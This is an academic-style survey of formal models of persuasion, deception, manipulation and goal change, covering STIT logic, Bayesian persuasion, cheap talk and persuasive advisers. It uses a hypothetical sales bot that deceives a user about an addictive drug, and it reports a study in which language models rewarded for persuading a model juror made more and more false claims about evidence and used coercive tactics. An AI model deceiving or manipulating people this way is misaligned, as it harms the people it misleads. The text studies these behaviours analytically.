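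Bonnet and colleagues hope that their definitions will support protection by software as well as by people. Such software would have to check formulas quickly, but *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* notes that even deciding whether a STIT formula can be true has turned out to be computationally hard. Bonnet and colleagues expect that the memory needed to decide this in their own logic grows only polynomially with the formula's length, but they leave the proof to later work.

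### Misleading someone with the truth

Suppose the bot writes only that nine out of ten customers were free of pain within a week, which is true, and John concludes that the drug is safe. Bonnet and colleagues say that they do not explicitly model deception by telling the truth, and that plain persuasion covers it. But their definition of deception refers to the belief that the persuader produces and does not mention the words used. The bot therefore deceives John if it knowingly brings him to believe that the drug is not addictive while believing that the drug is addictive, even if every word it writes is true.

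The definition misses a persuader who produces only true beliefs. If John is optimistic, he may learn that the drug stops pain and take it without ever determining whether it is addictive.

Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) show in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* that a cautious person can be just as easy to steer. Their simplest game can be told as a story about John after his recovery. One company owns two clinics. John picks a clinic, and the company then picks his treatment.

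| Clinic | Possible value to John | Worst case | Worst case after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 or 2 | 0 | 2 |
| South | 1 or 3 | 1 | 1 |

John does not know how the company chooses, so he compares the worst cases and goes south. There the company picks the treatment that pays it more, which happens to be the one worth 3 to John, and the company earns 2. Now suppose the company truthfully announces that it will give him the treatment worth 2 at the north clinic. John goes north because he can now be sure of more there than in the south. He gets 2 instead of 3, and the company earns 3 instead of 2.

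This does not always work. If the treatment the company planned to give at the north clinic were worth 0 to John, announcing it would not draw him there. But Artemov and Prud'homme prove that if each side makes n choices between two options, the company needs at most n true announcements to bring about any outcome that such announcements can produce. With ten choices each, there are over a million possible outcomes, and ten announcements are enough.

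John is vulnerable because he judges each clinic by its worst case and never asks why the company is telling him about the north clinic. If he thought about the company's interests, he might work out what it would do at the south clinic. This requires mind reading, which the cautious player in the game doesn't use because he doesn't reliably know how the other player reasons.

### After Ann removes the pills

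Bonnet and colleagues contrast persuasion with *regimentation*, influencing an agent by adding or removing options without changing its beliefs. Vera did this when she took the apple. They count Ann's removal of the pills as regimentation too, and derive that she influences John not to take the drug. His only remaining option is to do nothing, and they prove that a sole remaining option is always rational, for both optimists and pessimists.

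Ann does not influence John under Lorini and Sartor's 2014 definition, which requires that the influenced person could have done otherwise. They proved that if i influences j to make p true, then p is not inevitable at the next moment. Once the pills are gone, it is inevitable that John will not take one. Under the later definition, Ann does influence John, because the operator it uses, [j rstit], drops this requirement. Bonnet and colleagues mention that they could have used a deliberative version instead.

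The earlier definition seems better here because John did not choose to stop, whereas Hugo did choose the banana. Ann made it impossible for John to go on, just as Erik made it impossible for his mother to drive by hiding her car keys. Ann would influence John in the stricter sense if she left a box of ordinary painkillers in the cupboard and he chose to take one because he preferred them to nothing, since he could have refused. The difference also matters because Ann has not changed John's belief that the drug is safe, so he still has reason to order more.

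The bot's influence over John has a similar problem. One of the premises is that the bot knows John will choose rationally, whatever anyone does. In this logic, anything an agent knows in this way is true in every history that could follow from the present moment. So there is no history in which John reads the message, believes it and irrationally leaves the drug alone. An option is available to him only if he takes it in some history, so once he believes the message, he can only take the drug. He is then no freer than after Ann has emptied the cupboard. Bonnet and colleagues could avoid this by dropping the premise, since their definition of influence already includes the condition that John chooses rationally.

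### Manipulation

In ordinary language, the bot manipulated John. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that the word's meaning is contested and varies between fields. In medicine it may mean undermining a patient's consent by deceiving her, and in law it may mean getting someone to do something he did not originally intend. The bot's message fits both descriptions.

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, define manipulation as deliberately using a victim as an instrument while making sure that the victim does not notice. BIAT stands for "bringing it about that", and Bottazzi and Troquard defined help in the same kind of logic.

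Leturc and Bonnet needed a new operator because they think that the deliberative operator of STIT counts too much as deliberate. Suppose a man crashes his car on purpose to claim the insurance, and the crash kills somebody. The death was avoidable and his action ensured it, so he deliberatively saw to it that the person died. They object that he deliberately crashed the car but did not deliberately kill anyone. They therefore write E_i p when i's actions lead to p, side effects included, and Eᵈ_i p when p is a deliberate effect, which i must also know about. Apart from a clause that allows for whatever else the manipulator intends at the same time, the basic form of manipulation is:

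Eᵈ_i (E_j p ∧ ¬K_j Eᵈ_i E_j p)

Agent i manipulates agent j when i deliberately makes j's actions lead to p and deliberately keeps j from knowing that this is intentional. In *strong* manipulation j also acts deliberately, while in *soft* manipulation j need not. Manipulation can also be *destructive*, meaning that it prevents the victim from doing something, as when an attacker cuts a computer off from its network and keeps it from detecting the attack. The victim may not know about the manipulator's plan, or may not even believe there is one.

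They apply this to an online seller who tells a customer that he can trust the product and is "free to check" the information himself. Psychologists have found that telling people they are free to decide makes them more likely to comply. In one scenario, the seller is building trust to get the customer to buy. In another, the customer trusts the seller and buys, but the seller has no such plan. Because the customer cannot tell the two scenarios apart, he does not know about the plan in the first one, which makes it manipulation.

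This definition makes it less clear that the bot manipulates John. If he knows that a sales bot is trying to make him buy, it has concealed only that the drug is addictive, not that it is using him, so it deceives him without manipulating him. If the site looks like a source of neutral advice and he does not realise that anyone is selling him anything, the bot both deceives and manipulates him. The requirement of concealment also excludes some cases that many people would call manipulation. For example, a mother sighs that she will be spending Christmas alone, and her son sees what she is doing and comes anyway.

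Leturc and Bonnet define *coercion* by reversing the second part, so that the victim does know what the other is doing:

Eᵈ_i (Eᵈ_j p ∧ K_j Eᵈ_i Eᵈ_j p)

Their example of coercion is a robber with a gun, who wants his victim to know that he is under pressure, but the formula doesn't mention pressure. In another of their seller scenarios, the customer doesn't trust the seller but buys anyway, knowing that the seller meant to get him to buy, and they conclude that the seller has coerced him. By the same reasoning, a market trader who shouts "Buy my apples!" coerces everyone who buys them, if he deliberately causes both the purchase and the customer's awareness of what he is doing. The definition would have to include the threatened consequences of refusing to distinguish the trader from the robber.

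### Responsibility for what John does

Suppose John, now addicted, forges a prescription, and the bot deliberately got him to do it. Leturc and Bonnet prove a theorem that they connect with an old legal maxim, that whoever acts through another acts himself:

(Eᵈ_i E_j p ∨ Eᵈ_i Eᵈ_j p) → E_i p

The bot's actions lead to whatever it deliberately brings about, so they lead to John's producing a forged prescription. Whatever John's actions lead to is true, so the bot's actions also lead to a forged prescription.

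Leturc and Bonnet conclude that a manipulator shares responsibility for the victim's illegal acts. The theorem alone does not support this, because E_i includes side effects that nobody foresaw. The driver's actions also led to a death in this sense, though Leturc and Bonnet say he did not deliberately cause it. The better ground for blaming the bot's operator is the theorem's assumption that the bot deliberately got John to commit forgery. If the bot meant only to sell pills and the forgery was a side effect, the theorem does not apply.

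*Influence and Responsibility* (Lorini and Sartor, 2015) bases responsibility on influence instead. John commits the primary violation, and whoever caused him to commit it has *influence-based* responsibility, much as the law holds an accomplice responsible for a crime someone else carries out. This approach suits cases where the victim had a choice. The bot may have influenced John to forge something even though it did not strictly see to it that he did, since he could irrationally have declined. *The ethics of controllability as influenceability* (Sartor and Lorini, 2021) extends the analysis to autonomous artificial agents and defines both causal and normative responsibility for what others do. This extension matters for the company behind the bot, which may never have chosen the message's wording.

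A common alternative is to hold responsible anyone who could have prevented the outcome. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* calls this counterfactual responsibility and explains that it depends on the order of decisions when agents act in turn, because someone who no longer has a way to prevent an outcome is not responsible for it. If Ann gets home after John has become addicted, she is not responsible for his addiction. But if she was at home all along and never looked in the cupboard, she had a way to prevent it, just as the bot did.

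Most people would blame the bot's operator far more than Ann, and a theory based on influence should be able to explain why. The 2014 definition can't easily do so because it counts Ann as influencing John, just as it counted Vera as influencing Hugo when she ate the pear. By leaving the pills where they are, Ann ensures that John will take them if he chooses rationally, and she could have done otherwise. Under the knowledge requirement that Bonnet and colleagues added, she doesn't count as influencing him if she knew nothing about the pills. If she knew and did nothing, she still counts as influencing him, and separating her from the bot would require a further distinction between causing something and letting it happen.

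Whether the deception reduces John's own responsibility is a different question. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr) examines the view that John is less responsible because he was subject to another agent's will. The usual difficulty for this view is a case in which a natural force has the same effect. Suppose rain had washed the word "addictive" off the label and John had concluded that the drug was safe. He would have taken the same pill because of the same false belief, with no one else's will involved, and it is hard to see why he would be more to blame than when he was deceived.

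## A prosecutor and a judge: persuading someone who reasons correctly

The bot could sell John pills because he already trusted whatever it recommended. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether persuasion can work on someone who knows what the persuader wants and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant.

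The prosecutor and the judge both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and he must by law report its full result.

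### The best investigation

Imagine 100 such defendants, 30 of them guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that sometimes incriminates the innocent:

1. The judge has only two verdicts, so he needs only two results, one that incriminates the defendant and one that clears him.
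2. The investigation should always incriminate the guilty. Clearing a guilty defendant would lose a conviction and make the incriminating result less convincing.
3. Let x be the probability that it incriminates an innocent defendant. It then incriminates 30 guilty people and 70x innocent ones, so after an incriminating result the judge believes in guilt with probability 30 ÷ (30 + 70x).
4. She convicts only if this is at least 0.5, which requires 70x ≤ 30, or x ≤ 3/7.
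5. The prosecutor wants x to be as high as possible, so he chooses 3/7. The investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, and clears the other 40.

The judge therefore convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her reasoning is sound. After an incriminating result she thinks guilt is 50% likely, and half of those defendants are guilty. After a clearing result she correctly concludes that the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor has not deceived her, because he holds the same beliefs.

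Still, the investigation does not make the judge right more often. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 defendants. With the investigation, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. The prosecutor gets the whole benefit, and 30 innocent people who would have gone free are convicted.

### Spreading out beliefs

The investigation moves the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0 in 40% of cases and to 0.5 in the other 60%. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, her original belief. Someone who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect evidence to raise or lower her belief on average, or she would already have changed it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so every spread of beliefs that averages to the original belief results from some investigation.

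The persuader, whom economists call the sender, can therefore look for the best spread of beliefs instead of the best investigation. Let μ₀ be the prior and v(μ) the sender's expected payoff when the other side, the receiver, holds belief μ. The problem is then:

maximize E[v(μ)] subject to E[μ] = μ₀

The sender gains from persuasion if some such spread gives E[v(μ)] > v(μ₀).

We can find the prosecutor's best payoff by graphing his payoff against the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty. His payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A straight line between two points on the graph shows his average payoff when he spreads her belief between them. The best line for him runs from belief 0 and payoff 0 to belief 0.5 and payoff 1, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. The *concave closure* of the graph shows the highest payoff he can reach this way at every prior. If only 10% of defendants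 were guilty, he could still get 20% convicted. If 60% were guilty, the judge would convict without an investigation, so he should not investigate.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict changes abruptly when her belief reaches 0.5. Lowering her belief from 0.3 to 0 does him no harm, since she would have acquitted anyway, while raising it to 0.5 gets him a conviction. If she instead set a sentence in proportion to her belief, and he wanted the longest average sentence, the graph would be a straight line and no investigation would help him.

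### Misjudging the judge

The prosecutor's best investigation brings the judge exactly to her threshold for convicting, so the prosecutor has to know that threshold. It depends on the judge's aims. If she thought a wrongful conviction 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she would convict only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.6. For any threshold t above 0.3, the best investigation gets 0.3 ÷ t of defendants convicted.

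| Judge's real threshold | Convicted if he designs for 0.5 | Convicted if he designs for the real threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |

The prosecutor loses some convictions if he thinks the judge is stricter than she is, and all of them if he thinks she is more lenient. Suppose he believes her threshold is either 0.5 or 0.6. Designing the investigation for 0.6 gets him a conviction 50% of the time at either threshold, so he should design for 0.5 only if he is more than five-sixths sure of it. When his uncertainty leads him to choose 0.6, the judge gets better evidence. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) finds a similar effect when the judge has to learn from a sample of cases how reliable the investigation is. A little uncertainty about this makes the prosecutor provide more information than in the original model, which leaves her better off.

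The prosecutor also has to know the judge's prior. If she starts with a 0.25 probability of guilt, the incriminating result raises it only to about 0.44, and she acquits everyone. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study senders and receivers who start from different beliefs.

*Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) extends the model to include *framing*, which is wording that changes the receiver's prior belief before the signal arrives. Suppose the prosecutor's description of the case raises the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.4, although only 30% of such defendants are guilty. He can now incriminate two-thirds of the innocent, and she convicts about 77 people out of 100. She thinks half of the people she convicts are guilty, but only 39% are, so this extra influence depends on a false belief.

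### When the prosecutor can say anything

Now suppose the prosecutor investigates in private and can report whatever he likes. He will call every defendant guilty, so the judge will ignore him and acquit everyone. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), such talk can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, and it achieves nothing when their interests are directly opposed.

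Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens in between. Suppose a judge in a civil case has to award damages equal to the claimant's loss, which could be anything from 0 to €1 million with equal probability. Only the claimant's lawyer knows the loss, and he wants an award €120,000 above it. If the judge believed exact figures, the lawyer would inflate them all. But he can credibly tell her whether the loss is above or below €260,000, and she then awards the midpoint of that range, €630,000 or €130,000. The message is credible because he prefers the lower award when the loss is below €260,000 and the higher one when it is above. If the loss is exactly €260,000, he would like €380,000, which is €250,000 away from either award, so both messages suit him equally.

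In this kind of equilibrium, each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here €480,000, so a third interval would not fit. With a bias of €10,000, seven intervals could fit, and with a bias of €250,000 or more, the lawyer could convey nothing.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the lawyer's role and a number between 0 and 1. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, instead of the vague intervals the theory predicts. On a scale where 1 means that messages reveal everything, they averaged about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the theory allows 0.18. Telling them to maximize their payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct one in 20% to 99% of messages, so they could be strategically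 vague but did not do it unprompted. A judge who has learned this habit can subtract the bias and recover the true number, but one who takes the figure at face value pays €120,000 too much.

### Can real senders commit?

The prosecutor does better than he would with cheap talk only because he commits to reporting honestly, and the standard objection is that real senders can rarely make such a commitment. A prosecutor whose investigation cleared the defendant would like to hide the result and try again. If he secretly ran the same investigation twice and reported only the result he preferred, he would incriminate 67% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. A judge who suspected this would put the probability of guilt at 0.39 after an incriminating report and acquit everyone, so being able to cheat would hurt the prosecutor.

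Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that institutions often supply the commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept only trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. They also show that letting the sender withhold results makes no difference if he cannot fake them and the receiver knows the design, because she can treat silence as bad news. Kamenica (2019) considers this equivalence less important, since the full-commitment version is closer to the real institution in most applications. Where no commitment is possible, the model still gives an upper limit on what a sender can gain by communicating.

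Another reply is that some senders have no reason to cheat. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) assumes that the judge can observe only how often each message is sent. If 60% of reports must be incriminating, the prosecutor gains nothing by switching incriminating reports from guilty defendants to innocent ones, because he values every conviction equally. He also loses nothing by it, so he has no reason to be accurate either.

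In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the prosecutor investigates in secret and discloses only the results he likes, though they must be genuine. The judge doesn't know how many investigations the prosecutor could run. Suppose the judge thinks one and two are equally likely. The prosecutor can use a stricter investigation that incriminates an innocent person 32% of the time. Two attempts raise the chance of at least one incriminating result to about 54%, so the judge averages the two and gets 43%, or 3/7. That puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict, and the prosecutor still gets his 60% conviction rate.

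Their theorem requires that the prosecutor can always run at least one investigation and that the judge has some response, such as acquittal, that the prosecutor likes no better than any outcome of the original solution. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), however, finds that in many natural settings, enough uncertainty about the sender's type keeps him below the commitment payoff. These results don't help a sender who can forge evidence.

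If the judge could also commit in advance, to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, the prosecutor would do best to reveal everything, and she would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that the sender's advantage comes partly from moving first. It supports this with experiments on two reasoning models, the only two of five that reproduced known theoretical results well enough.

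### Language models as prosecutors and judges

Researchers who apply the theory to language models have to build the commitment into their setup. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) wrote it into the prompts, and the models reproduced classic results in scenarios such as courtrooms and recommendation letters. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader explains during the conversation how its messages depend on the facts. That explanation is also cheap talk unless the listener can check it.

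Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far models could move another model's stance on disputed claims, on a scale from 1 to 7. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, raised the listener's stance by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 with three. Training raised a small model's three-message gain from 0.21 to 0.38. Cheng and You attribute such gains to skill in choosing what to reveal, but the listeners may have been gullible. A Bayesian listener with a well-founded prior would not, on average, come to believe a claim more strongly, although her reported stance could still rise somewhat if small changes in belief tipped her into the next category. DeepSeek-R1's three-message gain also ranged from 1.06 to 1.81 depending on the listening model, and Cheng and You accept that these models are not perfectly rational.

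The order of evidence should not matter to a Bayesian judge who has heard all of it, so varying the order is a cleaner test of whether a judge reasons correctly. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models judge trials from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The larger models' beliefs roughly followed Bayes' rule, but all the models convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when instructed to update as Bayesians. Small models trained as prosecutors against a mix of judges, some biased, shifted judges' beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian judges.

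In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models as prosecutors, with nothing to enforce an honest report. They gave the models the evidence from Old Bailey cases and rewarded them almost entirely for raising a model juror's belief in guilt. When the juror's initial belief was 0.1, the smaller model's average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86 during training, and its false claims about the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

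Some of these claims were probably mistakes rather than lies, since the models also became worse at recognizing their own inventions. Yet models trained to spot inventions almost perfectly used about as many improper tactics as before. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Penalizing each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting their number by more than half, but it made the models somewhat less persuasive. The penalty mainly reduced coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change its stated belief, and had less effect on false and distorted evidence.

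## A healthy-eating adviser: changing what someone wants

The prosecutor got his convictions by changing what the judge believed about the defendant, without needing to change what the judge wanted. A healthy-eating adviser often has to change what the person wants too, because someone can know that vegetables are good for her and still not want to eat any.

In 2007, Irene Mazzotta, Fiorella de Rosis and Valeria Carofiglio of the University of Bari described Portia, a program that tries to persuade people to eat better and picks its arguments to suit the user. Its model of the user contains facts about her and general rules for inferring what she probably wants and how she will respond to rational and emotional arguments. These inferences are uncertain, so Portia makes them with Bayesian networks, which connect statements by probabilities. Before writing a message, it tries out different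 appeals on the model and selects the most promising.

Suppose an adviser of this kind estimates a 40% chance that Greta, one of its users, cares a lot about her health and an 80% chance that she cares a lot about her friends. Assume that an appeal to something she cares a lot about works half the time, and any other appeal works one time in ten. Telling her that vegetables are good for her heart then has a 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26% chance of success. Suggesting that she cook a vegetable curry for her friends has a 42% chance. If the two appeals work independently, a message that combines them has a 57% chance.

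Maria Miceli, de Rosis and Isabella Poggi distinguished two kinds of emotional appeal in 2006. An adviser can arouse an emotion now, for example by frightening Greta with an account of a neighbour's stroke, and rely on the goal that the fear produces. Or it can point out an emotion she will feel later, such as pride in having kept to her diet. The second kind is close to a rational argument, since the future feeling is one more consequence for her to weigh.

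It is hard to tell whether such a message has worked. Greta may call it persuasive but not want to change her diet, or want to change it but never do so. To find out where the persuasion failed, we need an account of the steps between a first wish and an action.

### The beliefs behind a goal

Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007), in *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, give such an account. They hold that a goal needs the support of suitable beliefs throughout its development into an intention. BDI models had mostly used two such beliefs, since a rational agent does not intend what it believes to be already true or impossible. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's 2006 talk of the same title sets out a much longer list, which they call tentative, and sorts it into four stages:

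1. *Activation:* a belief awakens the goal, which is now *active*.
2. *Evaluation:* the goal becomes *pursuable* unless the agent believes that it is already achieved, will come about by itself or is impossible.
3. *Deliberation:* the agent *chooses* the goal if it does not cost too much and does not lose out to a goal she prefers.
4. *Checking:* the goal becomes *executive*, or ready to act on, if nothing she believes about her abilities or circumstances stands in the way.

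Suppose Greta's goal is a diet with plenty of vegetables. The table gives an example of each kind of belief and what the adviser would have to convey.

| Stage | Kind of belief | What Greta might believe | What the adviser has to get across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Triggering: sets off a goal by association | Strokes happen to other people | A neighbour of her age has just had one |
| Activation | Conditional: meets the condition of a goal such as "if I am ill, I want to eat better" | She is perfectly well | Her blood pressure is high |
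| Evaluation | Satisfaction | She already eats plenty of vegetables | She eats one portion a day |
| Evaluation | Self-realisation | Her diet will improve by itself after the busy season | It did not improve last year |
| Evaluation | Impossibility | Nobody who works nights can eat well | Two of her colleagues do |
| Deliberation | Cost | Cooking would take an hour a day | It would take fifteen minutes |
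| Deliberation | Incompatibility | Cooking would use up the evenings she needs for a course | She can cook for the week on Sunday |
| Deliberation | Value | A quick dinner matters more than her health | Her health affects other things she cares about |
| Deliberation | Urgency | She can just as well start at sixty | Some of the damage will be permanent by then |
| Checking | Incompetence | She cannot cook vegetables well | She can follow a simple recipe |
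| Checking | Lack of conditions | No shop nearby sells fresh vegetables | Frozen ones will do |
| Checking | Means-end | She knows of nothing she could do that would make a difference | Adding peas and spinach to her usual pasta would |

Two goals can be incompatible in three ways. They may be impossible to achieve together, they may compete for the same resources, as in the table, or one may make the other unnecessary. Greta might think, for example, that her tablets already do everything for her blood pressure that vegetables could.

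The adviser wastes its effort if it addresses the wrong stage. Greta may be frightened about her heart and have decided to eat better but not know how to cook vegetables, and more warnings about strokes will not teach her. A partner model for this theory would therefore have to estimate which belief is holding her back as well as what she values.

Many of these beliefs matter only if Greta has them. In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's definitions, an active goal is pursuable when no belief counts against it, so she does not need to believe that a better diet is possible. An adviser that starts by telling her a better diet isn't too expensive may raise a doubt she didn't have.

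With these stages, Paglieri and Castelfranchi can define an intention to act later and an intention to act now. Here p is the intended result and A the intended action:

Future-directed intention = chosen goal p ∧ chosen goal A ∧ belief that A is a means to p

Present-directed intention = chosen goal p ∧ executive goal A ∧ belief that A is a means to p

On Sunday, Greta chooses to improve her diet and to put spinach in Thursday's pasta. On Thursday, once she checks that there is spinach in the freezer, she is ready to act. *Intentions in the Light of Goals* adds that such an intention can fail in two ways. She may forget the spinach, or she may eat it all month and still have a poor diet.

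The stages do not fit these formulas perfectly, because the future-directed intention already needs a means-end belief, which the list places one stage later. Paglieri and Castelfranchi ask whether the order is fixed, since people sometimes plan before they decide, and whether some stages run in parallel. They also leave open how emotion can activate a goal without a belief. If an adviser uses fear to activate a goal in Greta this way, correcting her beliefs may not remove it.

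### Promises and threats

So far the adviser has told Greta about consequences that it does not control. Someone who does control something she wants, or wants to avoid, can also make her a promise or a threat. Castelfranchi and Guerini (2007), in *Is It a Promise or a Threat?*, classify both by whether they are conditional and whether the speaker means to influence the hearer. Here is how four promises from Greta's partner, Nils, would fit:

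| | Meant to influence her | Not meant to influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | "If you eat vegetables all week, I'll take you to the cinema" | "If the shop has strawberries, I'll bring you some" |
| Unconditional | "I'll cook on Friday," so that she keeps the evening free | "I'll cook on Friday," just to let her know |

Threats divide in the same way. When Nils tells Greta "You'll be sorry!", he may be trying to get her to back down, or he may only be venting his anger.

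According to Castelfranchi and Guerini, every conditional promise meant to influence someone comes with a threat, though often a hidden one. When Nils promises to take Greta to the cinema if she eats her vegetables, the hidden threat is that he won't take her if she doesn't. He hasn't said this, and he could take her anyway without breaking his promise, but people usually infer it from a conditional promise.

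The wording of an offer therefore does not settle whether it is a promise or a threat. Castelfranchi and Guerini instead distinguish the two by the choice the hearer faces. A *substantial* promise gives her a choice between a gain and a missed gain, while a *substantial* threat gives her a choice between two losses. Suppose Greta's health insurer wants her to join a diet programme, and she would pay up to €60 a year to avoid the bother of changing her diet.

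| What the insurer does | If she joins | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts her premium by €100 if she joins | €40 better off than now | No change |
| Raises her premium by €100 unless she joins | €60 worse off than now | €100 worse off than now |

Financially, she does €40 better by joining in both cases, but she has reason to welcome the first offer and resent the second. The distinction depends on what counts as "now", which the parties can dispute. If the insurer had already announced a general increase of €100, it could describe the second offer as a discount.

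Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and Tacla, in *Measuring the Strength of Threats, Rewards, and Appeals in Persuasive Negotiation Dialogues*, take two conditions for success from Guerini and Castelfranchi. The hearer must find the speaker credible, and the goal at stake must be worth more to her than what the speaker asks of her. As *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips* points out, a threatened agent may accept an unappealing offer just to protect something more important.

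Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues add that a speaker can't choose which goal to threaten by importance alone. In their example, a passenger who missed a flight because of a schedule change wants a full refund, and the airline offers 20%. The passenger's software agent could threaten the airline's financial targets or its chances of winning an award, which the airline values equally. If the airline has already met its targets, threatening them is useless, but it can still lose the award. Their agents therefore use Castelfranchi and Paglieri's stages to judge how close a goal is to being achieved, and combine this with the goal's importance and the speaker's reputation. In tests, this approach produced more agreements than earlier approaches, with fewer arguments and negotiation rounds.

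By this measure, Nils would do better to offer Greta help with a race she is running next month than with a marathon she might run one day. He also needs a record of keeping his word. A larger threat may even be less effective. Greta would hardly believe Nils if he threatened to leave her for not eating her spinach. *My kingdom for a horse* (2011) proposes that threats, unlike promises, are more credible when they are proportionate.

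The adviser program cannot offer cinema tickets or raise a premium, so it can only use what Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues call *appeals*, which point to a reward that does not depend on the speaker. An example is "You will have more energy." For this appeal to persuade Greta, she has to believe that the adviser is right about vegetables, not that it will keep a promise.

### Sixteen ways to respond to a proposal

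Two people can hear the same proposal and change their goals quite differently. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, model this with a scheme psychiatrists developed for family therapy. The paper expresses the scheme in the situation calculus, a logic that describes the world as a series of situations, each resulting from an action in the previous one.

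The original example is about how to spend an evening, but dinner works equally well. Suppose the only options are a burger, pasta, salad and soup. Greta wants a burger or pasta, and the adviser proposes pasta or salad. The options then fall into four groups: soup, which neither mentioned; salad, which only the adviser wants; a burger, which only Greta wants; and pasta, which both want. A *relational style* specifies, for each group in that order, whether Greta accepts it (1) or not (0). This gives 2⁴ = 16 styles, seven of which are shown here.

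| Style | Code | What Greta now wants |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0000 | Nothing |
| Sharer | 0001 | Pasta |
| Maintainer of her own world | 0011 | A burger or pasta |
| Acceptor of the other's world | 0101 | Pasta or salad |
| Acceptor of both worlds | 0111 | A burger, pasta or salad |
| Acceptor of what is in neither world | 1000 | Soup |
| Total acceptor | 1111 | Anything |

De Giacomo and Lespérance build this into a logic in which goals have priorities and one goal can serve another. Greta's goal of a burger or pasta serves her higher-priority goal of having dinner. If her style is 0101, the change works like this:

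1. She drops the goal of a burger or pasta.
2. The logic finds the most specific goal that the old one served and that is compatible with the adviser's proposal. This is the goal of having dinner.
3. She adopts the goal of pasta or salad in the service of having dinner, with the same priority as the goal she dropped.

They prove that after the interaction the agent always has the goal its style dictates. That goal becomes an intention only if it is consistent with what the agent knows and with its more important intentions. If Greta's doctor has told her to avoid both pasta and raw vegetables, and she means to obey, she may still want one of them without intending to eat it.

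In experiments that De Giacomo and Lespérance cited, people used all sixteen styles but were mostly maintainers and sharers. This is discouraging for the adviser because neither style adds salad to what Greta wants, though a sharer does give up the burger. The styles can also change. Applying the sixteen functions to the styles themselves gives a table of 256 possible changes, which therapists have used to guide how they handle patients.

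The model describes how a goal changes but not why. It takes Greta's style as given, so the adviser's reasons for recommending salad make no difference. De Giacomo and Lespérance leave the choice of style, and how trust and emotion influence it, to later work.

### Roles and relationships

Greta might also change her diet because of her social role or relationships. *Social Mental Shaping* (Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman, 2001) extends the BDI model to cover such cases. An agent may adopt a belief, goal or intention, or find a new reason to keep one, because of its role, its relationship with another agent, or simply what it believes about another agent's mind.

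They treat a role as a set of beliefs, goals and intentions that come with a position. The intentions are mandatory, but the goals are optional. A secretary, for example, has to intend to deal with the boss's letters, but may decide against the goal of being friendly to everyone in the department. A social relationship exists when two agents occupy connected roles and mutually believe that they do. Their example of a boss and a secretary then runs as follows:

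1. The boss intends that a report be finished by a deadline.
2. The secretary believes that the boss intends this.
3. They have a social relationship as boss and secretary, which gives the boss the authority to impose this intention.
4. The secretary therefore also intends that the report be finished by the deadline.

Without authority, the fourth step is not automatic, and the secretary can decide. Panzarasa and colleagues distinguish four kinds of influence by what passes from one agent to the other: *imitation* for desires, *adoption* for goals, *adhesion* for intentions and *exploitation* for beliefs. In exploitation, for instance, a delivery man relies on the van driver to know the day's schedule and never looks at it himself.

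Their adoption is broader than goal adoption as Castelfranchi defines it. Under their definition, a salesman who learns that a rival aims to sell ten policies this week and sets himself the same target has adopted the rival's goal, even though he wants to make ten sales himself and would be happy to see the rival make none.

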